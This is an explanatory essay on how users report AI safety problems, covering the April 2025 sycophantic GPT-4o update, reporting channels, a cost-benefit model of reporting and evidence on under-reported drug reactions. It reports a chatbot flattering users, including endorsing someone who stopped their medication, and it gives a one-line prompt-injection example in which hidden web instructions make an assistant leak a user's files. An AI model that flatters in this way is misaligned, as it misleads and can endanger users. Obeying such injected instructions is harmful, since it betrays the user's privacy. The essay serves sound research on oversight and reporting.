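# Incentives for users to report AI safety problems: rewards, reporting burden and the design of reporting systems

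## What can a user report, and to whom?

User reporting of AI safety problems means users telling a developer, or an outside organization, that an AI system has behaved dangerously or in some other way it should not. Developers test their systems before release, but hundreds of millions of people then use them in ways that no test covered, and some encounter failures the developer has never seen. Whether they report these failures depends partly on how long a report takes, how much money is offered, whether they fear getting into trouble and whether they expect an answer. The people who design reporting systems can change each of these factors.

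One unusually well-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users almost regardless of what they told it. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by Gerken for the BBC, collects some of what users posted. One Reddit user said they had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication, and it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another user claimed it had praised them for steering a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into several animals. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential".

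According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery*, 2025). The episode lasted about five days from first rollout to full withdrawal.

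In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) attribute most of that speed to public complaints. They say OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people posted about it. OpenAI's own account lists user feedback alongside internal signals without ranking them, but the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this".

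In that first explanation, OpenAI also admitted giving too much weight to "short-term feedback", and on 2 May it gave more detail. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In this early assessment, it also lists changes to memory and to the freshness of the data as possible contributors. The ratings therefore probably made the flattery worse, but they may not have been the only cause.

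### Ratings, complaints and reports

OpenAI had plenty of feedback from users before the scandal, but it was misleading. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and users may well like an answer because it flatters them. A thumbs-down is more useful, but on its own it doesn't show whether the answer was dangerous or just dull.

The posts on X and Reddit contained the detail that the ratings lacked, but they weren't addressed to anyone in particular. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the posts worked because likes and reposts roughly showed how many people agreed, and because the flaw suited social media, as it affected nearly every user and made funny screenshots. A failure that harms a small group in an undramatic way is less suited to spreading like this. Around the same time, Reddit users described people who had slid into "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with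 ChatGPT, and no comparably quick action followed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix, since no single rollback would have solved it.

A report describes a particular problem and reaches someone able to act on it, whether or not it arrives on a form. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had. The senders were not complaining, but Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. The company's strategy chief told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was how the behaviour got "on our radar".

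OpenAI released the update anyway, so reaching the right person isn't always enough. The company's own staff had also raised concerns without stopping the release. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said that the new version felt off, but trial users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily, and the company gave those results more weight. The later rollback fixed only part of what people had complained about. It restored the version from late March, which Altman's post had included among the flattering ones. The outcry therefore reversed the sudden change for the worse, but a milder form of the same problem remained for months.

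### What counts as reportable

Writers on AI safety use several terms for what a user might report, and the differences matter because many channels accept only some kinds of report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and set out four definitions, which are slightly simplified below with an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
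| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy |
| Incident | A real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened | A person goes to hospital after a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT; Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nine such cases |
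| Hazard | A set of conditions that could lead to an incident | ChatGPT's safety guardrails can "degrade" in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that could lead to an incident; the security profession's word, which usually implies that an attacker could exploit it | A web page contains hidden instructions that make an AI assistant send its user's private files to a stranger (a prompt injection) |

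"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms, and it covers problems that have hurt nobody yet. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have almost the same definition. The main difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security people say "vulnerability".

The broad definition of "flaw" includes violations of implicit policies, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a model has violated one. Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition of a flaw involves a choice about what behaviour is acceptable. Users face a more practical difficulty, because several of the surveyed channels take only vulnerabilities. Somebody who has just read an alarming answer does not think of it as a hazard or a vulnerability.

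### Where a report can go

The easiest reporting channel to reach is the button inside the product. According to an OpenAI help page, a ChatGPT user taps the thumbs-down icon under an answer, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. The same icon is used for rating answers, so a user who stops after the first tap submits only a rating.

A disclosure programme accepts reports of flaws under published rules, with or without payment. These rules may exclude the kinds of problems an ordinary user is likely to notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" and directs people with safety concerns to a separate email address. That address also takes reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce content its developer meant it to refuse.

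A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports that meet its published rules. Most bounties began with security flaws, but in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

Public incident databases are independent of AI companies. The AI Incident Database, for instance, collects cases from the news, whichever company made the system. Such databases help researchers see trends, but the people who run them cannot fix the models involved.

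A coordinating body passes a report from the person who found a flaw to every company the flaw affects, and helps them all agree on when to publish. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software and has begun to take AI cases. AI needs this coordination because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a centre dedicated to this work in AI. FLARE-AI is meant to do part of the job through a single form that can send one report to many recipients.

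Regulators have powers that the other recipients lack. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints from the public to the banks concerned, and the law requires the banks to respond. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers may first hear of these incidents from users.

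One developer may run several of these channels at once. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a disclosure policy, bug bounties, an email address for safety issues and open contact with researchers.

### What happens to a report

Suppose that the Reddit user with the medication story had also reported it to OpenAI.

A user can submit a report through the thumbs-down menu or through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form, which asks for a link to the content and an explanation, and has the sender attest that the information is truthful. Much of the form's wording concerns content that breaks OpenAI's usage policies or the law, so it fits an abusive shared link better than a bad answer in a private chat.

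The recipient then triages reports, an initial sorting by validity, severity and the team responsible. For example, a safety team would handle an answer that endorses stopping medication, and a security team would handle a prompt injection. Reports sometimes go to the wrong team, and OpenAI's two bounty teams may move a submission from one track to the other (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*). Triage also deals with nuisance reports. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company may stop processing notices from users who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

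An engineer then has to reproduce the failure. Repeating the same steps often reproduces a fault in ordinary software, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. An engineer therefore can't tell from one screenshot whether the failure occurs once in two attempts or once in ten thousand. For this reason, Longpre and Appel recommend that a report state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts, but few ordinary users could supply that. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted simpler details: the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the person used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. In April 2025, even a good report would have been out of date within days, because anyone who tried the same prompt after the rollback would have reached a different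 model.

A problem may get a quick, partial fix before a thorough one. OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of deciding to act and replaced the model over the following day. Developing tests to catch sycophancy before a release took longer, and GPT-5, a default model less inclined to validate its users, arrived only in August.

The last stage is the reply. OpenAI tells senders on its form to expect an acknowledgement. It promises to notify the content's owner if it takes action over a policy violation, but it doesn't promise to notify the person who sent the report, who may learn only that the message arrived. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which reporters can stay in touch, anonymously if necessary, while the developer reproduces and mitigates the flaw. They point out that many companies offer only an email address, which can't do this.

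### Two kinds of reporter

The medication post probably came from an incidental reporter, someone who comes across a flaw during ordinary use. The person who asked the toaster question seems to have gone looking for a flaw, as professional researchers do more methodically. Among the posts of April 2025, Dai and colleagues found both people who noticed that the model had become worse at tasks they knew well and people who provoked it for amusement.

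Professionals and incidental reporters need different things from a reporting channel. A professional can write out the steps to reproduce a flaw, knows the vocabulary, and may want payment or the freedom to publish. Professionals also run a legal risk that casual users seldom face, since terms of service may forbid the automated querying that systematic testing requires. An incidental reporter may have only one conversation to show and may not know which version of the model produced it, but knows what the answer meant in a real situation, which no hired tester can fully imitate.

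Designers of reporting systems have heard far more from professionals than from everyday users. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, academics, bounty platforms and incident databases. The people who tested early versions of their form by filing reports were security researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The needs of everyday users came up in the discussions, and the form includes plain-language labels and "unknown" options for them, but the consultation had no separate group of such users.

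Most of the measured evidence on what makes people report comes from drug safety and software security, because both fields have long records of reporting. Doctors and patients who notice a drug reaction resemble incidental reporters, while bug hunters in software security are closer to professional reporters.

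## Why do people who notice a problem often not report it?

Several steps must succeed before anyone outside a conversation learns of a failure in it, and filling in a form is one of the later ones. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

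Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much of a common medicine, and the child becomes drowsy. For the case to appear in an incident database, the parent first has to notice that something is wrong (detection) and trace it to the chatbot's answer, although the illness itself might explain the drowsiness (attribution). A record has to survive, which it may not if the parent deletes the chat (recording). Someone with access to that record has to report it (disclosure). The database's staff then have to find the report (capture), and the case has to meet their definition of an incident (scope). A parent who writes directly to the developer doesn't depend on a database's staff to find the case, but the developer also has rules on scope.

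### How the losses multiply

Each filter acts only on the cases that got through the one before, so the losses compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system gives 10,000 harmful answers in a month. Users notice half of them, which leaves 5,000, and blame the AI for 40% of those, which leaves 2,000. In 20% of those cases the user knows of a reporting channel, which leaves 400, and in 5% of those the user finishes the form. The developer receives 20 reports, one for every 500 harmful answers.

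If the developer doubled the share of people who know of the channel, it would receive 40 reports. Doubling the share at any other stage would have the same effect. Doubling all four would multiply the total by 16, to 320.

Some of these stages have much more room for improvement than others. Users already notice half of the failures, so that share can at most double, while the share who finish the form could in principle rise twentyfold. The real gains would probably be smaller, because the stages affect one another. For example, people who learn of a channel from an advertisement may be less determined than people who went looking for one, so fewer of them may finish the form.

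The filters also distort which harms appear common in the database. Mengesha and colleagues warn that biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively". If one kind of harm is half as likely as another to get through each of the six filters, it will appear in the database one sixty-fourth as often, even if the two are equally common. The harms most likely to get in are sudden and dramatic, obviously involve AI, and happen to vocal English speakers with resources. As an example of a harm unlikely to get in, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the system goes out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

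Working mainly from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 people in the United States had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database contained 12 matching entries for that year, only six of which concerned individual people. The estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users, and the researchers allow for it being wrong by a factor of two. Most of these conversations also probably led to no injury that a newspaper could have covered. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close together. They conclude that for harms this private, surveys and company data have to replace individual reports.

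### What a report costs and what it brings

People who have noticed a failure, blamed the AI and found a channel still have to decide whether to use it. A simple model of that decision compares what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. They report if

p(V + R) + S > C + qL

On the left, p is the chance that the recipient accepts the report, V is the value of a fix to the reporter, R is the reward, and S is the satisfaction of reporting, which the reporter gets regardless of the outcome. On the right, C is the value of the time the reporter spends, q is the chance of a penalty, such as a banned account, and L is the size of that penalty.

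A long form can make a report not worth the reporter's time, even when there is a reward. Suppose a company pays 250 dollars for each report it accepts, accepts 5% of reports and has a form that takes 40 minutes. The reporter values time at 30 dollars an hour and, for simplicity, cares only about the money and has nothing to fear. The expected reward is 12.50 dollars and the time costs 20 dollars, so the report isn't worth making. With a 10-minute form, the time costs 5 dollars and the report is worth making. Forty minutes is realistic for a careful report. Reumerman, Tichelaar and colleagues (2021), in *Medical students as adverse drug event managers, learning about side effects*, cite an average of 30 to 40 minutes for a doctor reporting a drug reaction.

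If the company kept the long form and raised the reward instead, it would have to offer more than 400 dollars, while anything above 100 dollars is enough with the short form. Cutting half an hour from the form is therefore worth as much to this reporter as adding 300 dollars to the reward. The reporter spends time on every report but is paid for only one in twenty, so the fewer reports a company accepts, the more a short form is worth compared with a large reward.

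This comparison assumes that reports on the short form are just as likely to be accepted. If the form saves half an hour by leaving out details that engineers need to reproduce the failure, the company may accept fewer reports. In this example, the acceptance rate could fall from 5% to 2% before the short form stopped being worth filling in.

Even a fairly small fear of losing an account can also stop someone from reporting. If the reporter sees a 1% chance of losing an account worth 1,000 dollars, that adds 10 dollars to the expected cost of reporting, and even the 10-minute form is no longer worth filling in. The decision depends on the risk the reporter perceives, so users may stay silent even if the company has never banned anyone for a report, because they don't know that.

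### Why people leave it to others

Most channels for ordinary users pay nothing, so the value of a fix and the satisfaction of reporting have to outweigh the time and effort. For any one user, the value of a fix is usually tiny. If repairing a flaw would be worth one cent to each of 100 million users, the repair is worth a million dollars altogether, and even a report with a 5% chance of acceptance has an expected value of 50,000 dollars to users as a group. But the person who writes the report spends 20 dollars' worth of time on it, for an expected personal benefit of a twentieth of a cent.

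Everyone benefits when somebody reports a problem, but each person benefits more when someone else does the reporting, which economists call a free-rider problem. If a flaw is widespread, a user may also reasonably assume that others have already reported it and that one more report would change little. That assumption is much less safe for a rare flaw, but a user who has seen a strange answer once usually can't tell whether the flaw is rare or widespread.

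People who notice a problem may no longer have a personal reason to want it fixed. Someone who gets an alarming answer from a chatbot can ask again or switch to another one. Similarly, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) lists among patients' reasons for not reporting that the reaction had cleared up or that they had stopped taking the drug.

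Some people report problems without payment because they want to protect others. Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues (2017), in *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed the research on patients and found that their main motive was to prevent similar suffering in others. Reumerman and colleagues found the same when they questioned 62 patients with drug reactions at an Amsterdam hospital. Fifty of the patients gave the highest rating to protecting others, while only 13 gave it to receiving a personal letter of feedback. Their answers are good evidence that people want others to be safe, but not that they would spend 40 minutes reporting a problem, because medical students reported the reactions for them and the patients had no form to fill in.

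Concern for others doesn't fit neatly under S either. Someone who reports out of duty gets the satisfaction regardless of the result, but someone who wants to protect other people gets what they want only if the recipient acts, so the benefit shrinks as p falls. A company that never tells reporters what happened gives them little reason to think p is above zero, which probably discourages people who report to protect others more than those who report out of duty.

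The public posts about GPT-4o in April 2025 are easier to explain with this model than formal reports would have been, because posting a screenshot takes a minute or two and users get likes whether or not OpenAI does anything.

People seem to vary widely in their willingness to report without a reward. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that neither of the two public incident databases they examined offered any incentive to contribute. In May 2024, four named people accounted for about half of the 657 incidents in one of them, the AI Incident Database, though some of the four may have been doing so as part of their jobs. By 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods sent in articles they had happened to read. A few committed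 volunteers can keep a database of news stories going, but not a database of failures in other people's private conversations.

### What doctors and patients say

A model like this one is easy to make up, so it's worth comparing with what non-reporters say. Drug-safety researchers have been asking them the longest. In 1976 William Inman, a British drug-safety specialist, proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions (harmful, unintended effects of medicines). The list became known as the "seven deadly sins" and includes complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market) and diffidence (the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion). Inman also accused doctors of wanting money and of saving up interesting cases to publish themselves. He revised the list twice and later researchers added to it, so it now has well over seven reasons.

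In 2009, Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues sorted the findings of 45 studies under Inman's headings. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that they found ignorance in 95% of the studies, lethargy in 77% and diffidence in 72%. Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise with newer studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), which covers 65 studies from 36 countries. The table gives the 2023 review's counts for the main reasons, the part of the model each reason affects, and what a payment could do about it.

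| Reason for not reporting | Studies (of 65) | Average share of respondents | Part of the model | What payment could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance: failing to recognise a reaction, or not knowing what to report, where or how | 56 | 37.8% | None; the person never gets as far as the choice | Little, unless news of the payment also spreads news of the channel |
| Lethargy: lack of time or interest, effort, forgetting | 55 | 33.3% | C | Make up for the time |
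| Complacency: only safe drugs are on sale | 30 | 28.6% | V | Little |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish | 29 | 26.9% | qL | Outweigh mild embarrassment |
| Insecurity: nobody can be sure that the drug was to blame | 22 | 34.4% | p | Bring in more doubtful cases, without making them less doubtful |
| No form available | 22 | 37.4% | C | Almost nothing; supplying the form is the remedy |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% | qL | Outweigh a small risk, but not a large one |
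| Indifference: one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 23.5% | V | Supply a different motive |
| Belief that reporting should earn a reward | 14 | 22.2% | R | Remove the objection |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29.4% | p and S | Little, except that a payment is itself a reply |

Ignorance and lethargy appear in far more studies than the other reasons, but a study can report a reason only if its questionnaire covered it. The shares of respondents who gave each reason are much closer together. Lack of feedback, for example, appears in only six studies, but nearly 30% of respondents in those studies mentioned it. These shares are averages from different questionnaires given to different professions, so a gap of a few percentage points between two reasons means very little.

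García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that little has changed since 2009. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the earlier review drew mostly on European studies, while about two-thirds of the later studies come from Asia and Africa. The comparison could therefore miss an improvement in reporting in Europe. The similar findings are better evidence that doctors, nurses and pharmacists in very different health systems give much the same reasons for not reporting.

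Patients resemble ordinary AI users more closely than health professionals do, because they have no professional duty to report and may only ever have one case. Researchers have studied them much less. Costa and colleagues found just 13 studies, in which the most frequent reasons for not reporting were ignorance (10 studies), complacency (6) and lethargy (6). Depending on the study, 11% to 73% of patients gave reasons classed as ignorance and 4% to 17% gave reasons classed as lethargy. Among health professionals, the average for lethargy was a third.

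Al Dweik and colleagues found that most patients didn't know that reporting systems existed. People can't be put off by a form they have never heard of, so this finding doesn't show that patients don't mind long forms. If a campaign told them about the systems, some would probably still not report, but because the form was too long. Similarly, an AI company may learn that its form is too long only after it advertises its reporting channel.

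Another obstacle is that people, even professionals, don't always know what they should report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) gives figures from nine surveys in which between 58% and 94% of respondents agreed that one needs to be sure a drug caused a reaction before reporting it. They were mistaken, because these systems are meant to collect suspicions, which analysts then search for patterns. AI users seem at least as likely to make this mistake, because a person looking at one bad answer can't easily tell whether the model has a flaw, the question was badly worded or the answer was a fluke.

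Not reporting is sometimes reasonable, however. In *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, 76% of physicians said that they hadn't reported a reaction because it was already well known, and 71% because it was too trivial. They were most likely to report serious, previously unknown effects of new drugs. One more report of a familiar side effect adds little, and paying for such reports would mostly buy duplicates. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because users have much less idea of what the developer already knows. A doctor can look up a drug's known side effects, but there is no equally standard list of a chatbot's known failures.

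### What money could change

Based on these figures, payment is most likely to motivate people who know where to report but don't think it's worth their time. It could also motivate people who believe that one report makes no difference, since they would be paid even if it didn't. In both cases, people have to believe the company will pay. Someone who expects the company to reject their report will be as doubtful of payment as of a fix.

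Payment can do much less for people who didn't notice the failure, didn't connect it with the AI or never heard of the channel. In the invented example above, 9,600 of the 10,000 cases are lost before the user reaches a reporting form. However large the reward, it could produce at most 400 reports, unless publicity for it also led more people to look for failures or told them where to report them. A bounty may well do this among professional researchers, who follow such announcements, but it is less likely to reach someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

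When people stay silent because they are unsure whether they have found a problem, payment could increase the number of reports without resolving their doubt. A user who isn't sure that an answer was dangerous may report it anyway for a chance at 250 dollars. Some of these reports would be valuable, and a system meant to collect suspicions should encourage them. But the recipient would still have to sort the valuable reports from the rest, and if it accepted a smaller share of reports as a result, the expected reward would fall for everyone.

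### Stated reasons and real ones

These reasons are self-reported, so they may not be the real ones. "I didn't have time" is more respectable to tell a researcher than "nobody was paying me" or "I couldn't be bothered". In *Strengthening the Bolivian pharmacovigilance system*, health workers rated the importance of reporting at 9.6 out of 10, but their actual reporting scored 4.7, so people who sincerely approve of reporting evidently don't always do it.

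Reumerman and colleagues got closer to real decisions by asking doctors about particular patients. Over a year, their team of medical students looked for serious or previously unknown drug reactions on two wards of the Amsterdam hospital, and reported 65 of them. The researchers then asked the doctors in charge why they had not reported these reactions. The doctors gave 146 reasons, covering 56 of the cases. Lack of time accounted for 52 of the reasons, indifference for 33 and ignorance for 24, mainly the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Nobody mentioned money or fear of a lawsuit. The doctors all accepted that the reactions were worth reporting.

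Pharmacists in Ghana gave a different impression. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* reports why 210 pharmacists thought reactions go unreported in general. About 21% cited the lack of a reward and 25% cited fear of legal consequences, though far more (66%) said that forms were unavailable. The many differences between Ghanaian pharmacies and a Dutch teaching hospital could explain the contrast, but people may also find it easier to say that their colleagues are interested in money than to admit that they are themselves.

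Payment might still lead some doctors to report more, even though the Dutch doctors did not mention money in their answers. In the model, "I had no time" and "it didn't pay enough" both mean that the reporter gets too little in return for the time and effort. A payment large enough to make up for the time might therefore persuade someone who would never name money as a reason. It wouldn't help a doctor who has no spare half hour in a shift, but a shorter form would help both kinds of doctor.

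Surveys of non-reporters also tend to miss the people who most dislike forms. None of the 13 patient studies described the people who didn't respond, and the largest, an Australian internet survey with 4,981 participants, had a response rate of 6%. García-Abeijon and colleagues found the same gap in the research on professionals. People who ignore questionnaires probably ignore reporting forms too, in which case these surveys underestimate how much the effort of reporting deters people.

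Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing people who report with people who don't, instead of asking them for explanations. *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals* (Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues, 2014) did this with 1,164 health workers in Uganda. The odds of having made a report in the past year were 1.7 times as high among those who knew whom to report to, and 2.9 times as high among those who had ever encountered a fatal reaction. These results are consistent with the idea that knowing where to report and the seriousness of the harm both matter, but they don't establish causation. For example, some people may have learned where to report by making a report.

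Experiments are better evidence than either method because researchers can change one condition and watch what people do. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that financial incentives have increased reporting when researchers tried them, although in the surveys that mentioned money, an average of only 22% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting.

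## How much goes unreported where it has been measured?

A pile of reports gives no clue to how many cases are missing from it. If a regulator receives 30 reports of a reaction to a drug, the drug may have harmed 30 people or 3,000. To find out, researchers need a second count of cases, one that doesn't depend on anybody's decision to report. They then calculate

under-reporting rate = 1 − (cases reported ÷ cases counted)

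If hospital records show 500 cases and 30 of them reached the regulator, the reporting rate is 6% and the under-reporting rate is 94%.

The second count usually comes from active surveillance, in which researchers look for cases themselves by reading medical records, phoning patients or running a survey. Any error in that count makes the reporting rate wrong too. If the hospital records missed half of the cases, the true total was 1,000 and only 3% reached the regulator. The count also has to be independent of the reports. If researchers compile their list of cases partly from the reports, they will mostly miss unreported cases, and the reporting rate will look too high.

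When there is no complete list of cases, researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting rate from two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a search of records finds 200 cases, the regulator has 50 reports, and 10 cases appear in both. The search found a fifth of the reported cases. If it also found a fifth of all cases, there were about 1,000 in total and the reporting rate is 5%. The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Serious cases tend to be on both, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated reporting rate too high.

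Researchers also have to decide which cases to count. In the previous section's invented example, an AI system gave 10,000 harmful answers and the developer received 20 reports. That is 0.2% of all harmful answers, 0.4% of those that users noticed, 1% of those they blamed on the AI, and 5% of those where they also knew of a reporting channel. All four rates are correct, but the highest is 25 times the lowest.

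### The 94% figure

The best-known measurement comes from drug safety. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those reported to local, regional or national systems. They included any study that gave a number, whatever its method, and obtained 43 estimates. The median under-reporting rate across the studies was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

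Those percentages imply very different numbers of cases, even though they are close together. If 82% of cases go unreported, each report represents between five and six cases. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50. A regulator with 100 reports would therefore estimate about 560, 1,700 or 5,000 cases, depending on where its reporting system fell within the middle half of these studies.

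Hazell and Shakir found only partial support for the idea that doctors report serious reactions much more reliably than others. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. Another 19 studies each followed a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

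### Why Canada and Australia differ

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening drug reaction that makes large areas of skin blister and peel. It is hard to overlook, so it is a good test of whether doctors report what they see. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) found that Canada's national monitoring programme received 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000, six of which involved deaths.

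They compared these reports with two counts of cases. They wrote to 22 burn centres, and the 14 that answered had admitted 250 patients with toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting rate of 10%. They also searched hospital discharge records for the relevant diagnostic code, which covers milder skin conditions too. The code appeared 4,349 times, and they estimated that 674 of those cases (15.5%) were toxic epidermal necrolysis, which gives a reporting rate of 4%.

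Later writers tend to repeat the lower figure. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, for example, gives only the 4%. But the total of 674 cases depends heavily on the estimate of 15.5%, and it seems too high for such a rare condition. Mittmann and colleagues put the incidence at 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people a year. Canada had about 30 million people at the time, so six years should have produced roughly 70 to 230 cases, fewer than the 250 patients whom burn centres alone said they had treated. The burn centres' count is more reliable, so 10% is probably the better estimate, though it is too high if many patients went to hospitals that didn't answer or had no burn unit.

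The reporting rate in an Australian study was far higher. *More than skin deep* (Graudins, Trubiano and colleagues, 2016) used hospital codes and databases to find patients with severe skin reactions over about ten years. Nearly half had toxic epidermal necrolysis, so the illnesses were similar to those in Canada. Of the 81 patients whose reaction was due to a drug, 71.6% had a report on file, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

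Part of the gap probably arises because the studies counted reports to different bodies. In Canada, a report counted only if it reached the national programme. The Australian study covered a single hospital, and several of its researchers worked at Alfred Health, a Melbourne hospital network with its own committee for drug reactions. *Adverse Drug Reactions Reported by Healthcare Professionals* (Aung, Tang and colleagues, 2018) says that this committee meets every two weeks, checks each diagnosis, sends written advice to the doctors and the patient, and forwards relevant reports to the national regulator. If the 71.6% refers to reports that reached this committee, as seems likely, the share that reached the regulator could be lower. Another Australian study, of severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs at several hospitals, found that 43.7% of 222 episodes were reported to the hospitals'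 own systems.

The hospital network's pharmacists also treat reporting as a core part of their job, and they filed 85% of the committee's 555 reports in 2015 and 2016. A specialist hospital with such a system should report a larger share of its cases than the average Canadian hospital. The databases the researchers searched for patients may also have included the committee's own records, in which case the count of cases wasn't fully independent of the reports.

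The same network seems to miss most ordinary reactions. Over those two years the committee received reports of 390 reactions that had begun in hospital, while the network recorded nearly 112,000 episodes of inpatient care. Studies elsewhere suggest that 10% to 17% of hospital patients have a drug reaction. If that range applied in Melbourne, the committee learned of only about 2% to 3.5% of reactions. This estimate is rough because one patient may account for several episodes, but it suggests that a hospital can report more than 70% of cases of a dramatic reaction and less than 5% of reactions in general.

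### Reports that stop halfway

A study from Ghana shows even more clearly that how much goes unreported depends on where a report has to arrive. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues examined the records of Ho, a municipality of about 200,000 people, from 2015 to 2019 (*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2023). They found more than 1,200 suspected reactions, 36 (3%) of which had reached the national centre.

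Of the missing cases, 1,188 had reached the municipal health office, but nobody had sent them on. They came from public health programmes such as school deworming. Only four cases had got no further than the health facility, so health workers had reported nearly everything they recorded to the municipal office.

Buabeng and colleagues had good reason to count the reports that reached the national centre. It is the only place where experts assess whether the drug was to blame, and a report that sits in a municipal office can't help reveal a pattern. Still, the remedy in Ho was to forward the forms, and rewards for nurses or a shorter form would have achieved very little. The 3% also leaves out any reaction that nobody wrote down, so it reflects only the losses between offices.

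Comparing two official totals can also produce impossible reporting rates. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme with hospital admissions for 20 types of drug reaction. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0 to 130%, and reached 168% for fatal reactions. A true reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so for some reactions the hospital records must have missed cases or classified them differently. The lower ratios may contain the same errors without being obviously wrong. Matching individual patients across the two sources avoids this problem.

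### Mild and severe cases

Rates vary more widely among newer studies than among older ones. Much of the variation arises because some studies counted milder reactions than others.

One of the higher reporting rates comes from a Chinese hospital study of cancer drugs from January 2026, *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*. Active monitoring found 160 reactions, while spontaneous reporting over the same period produced 50. If all 50 were among the 160, the reporting rate was 31% overall, 16% for mild reactions (15 of 95), 44% for moderate ones (20 of 45) and 75% for severe ones (15 of 20).

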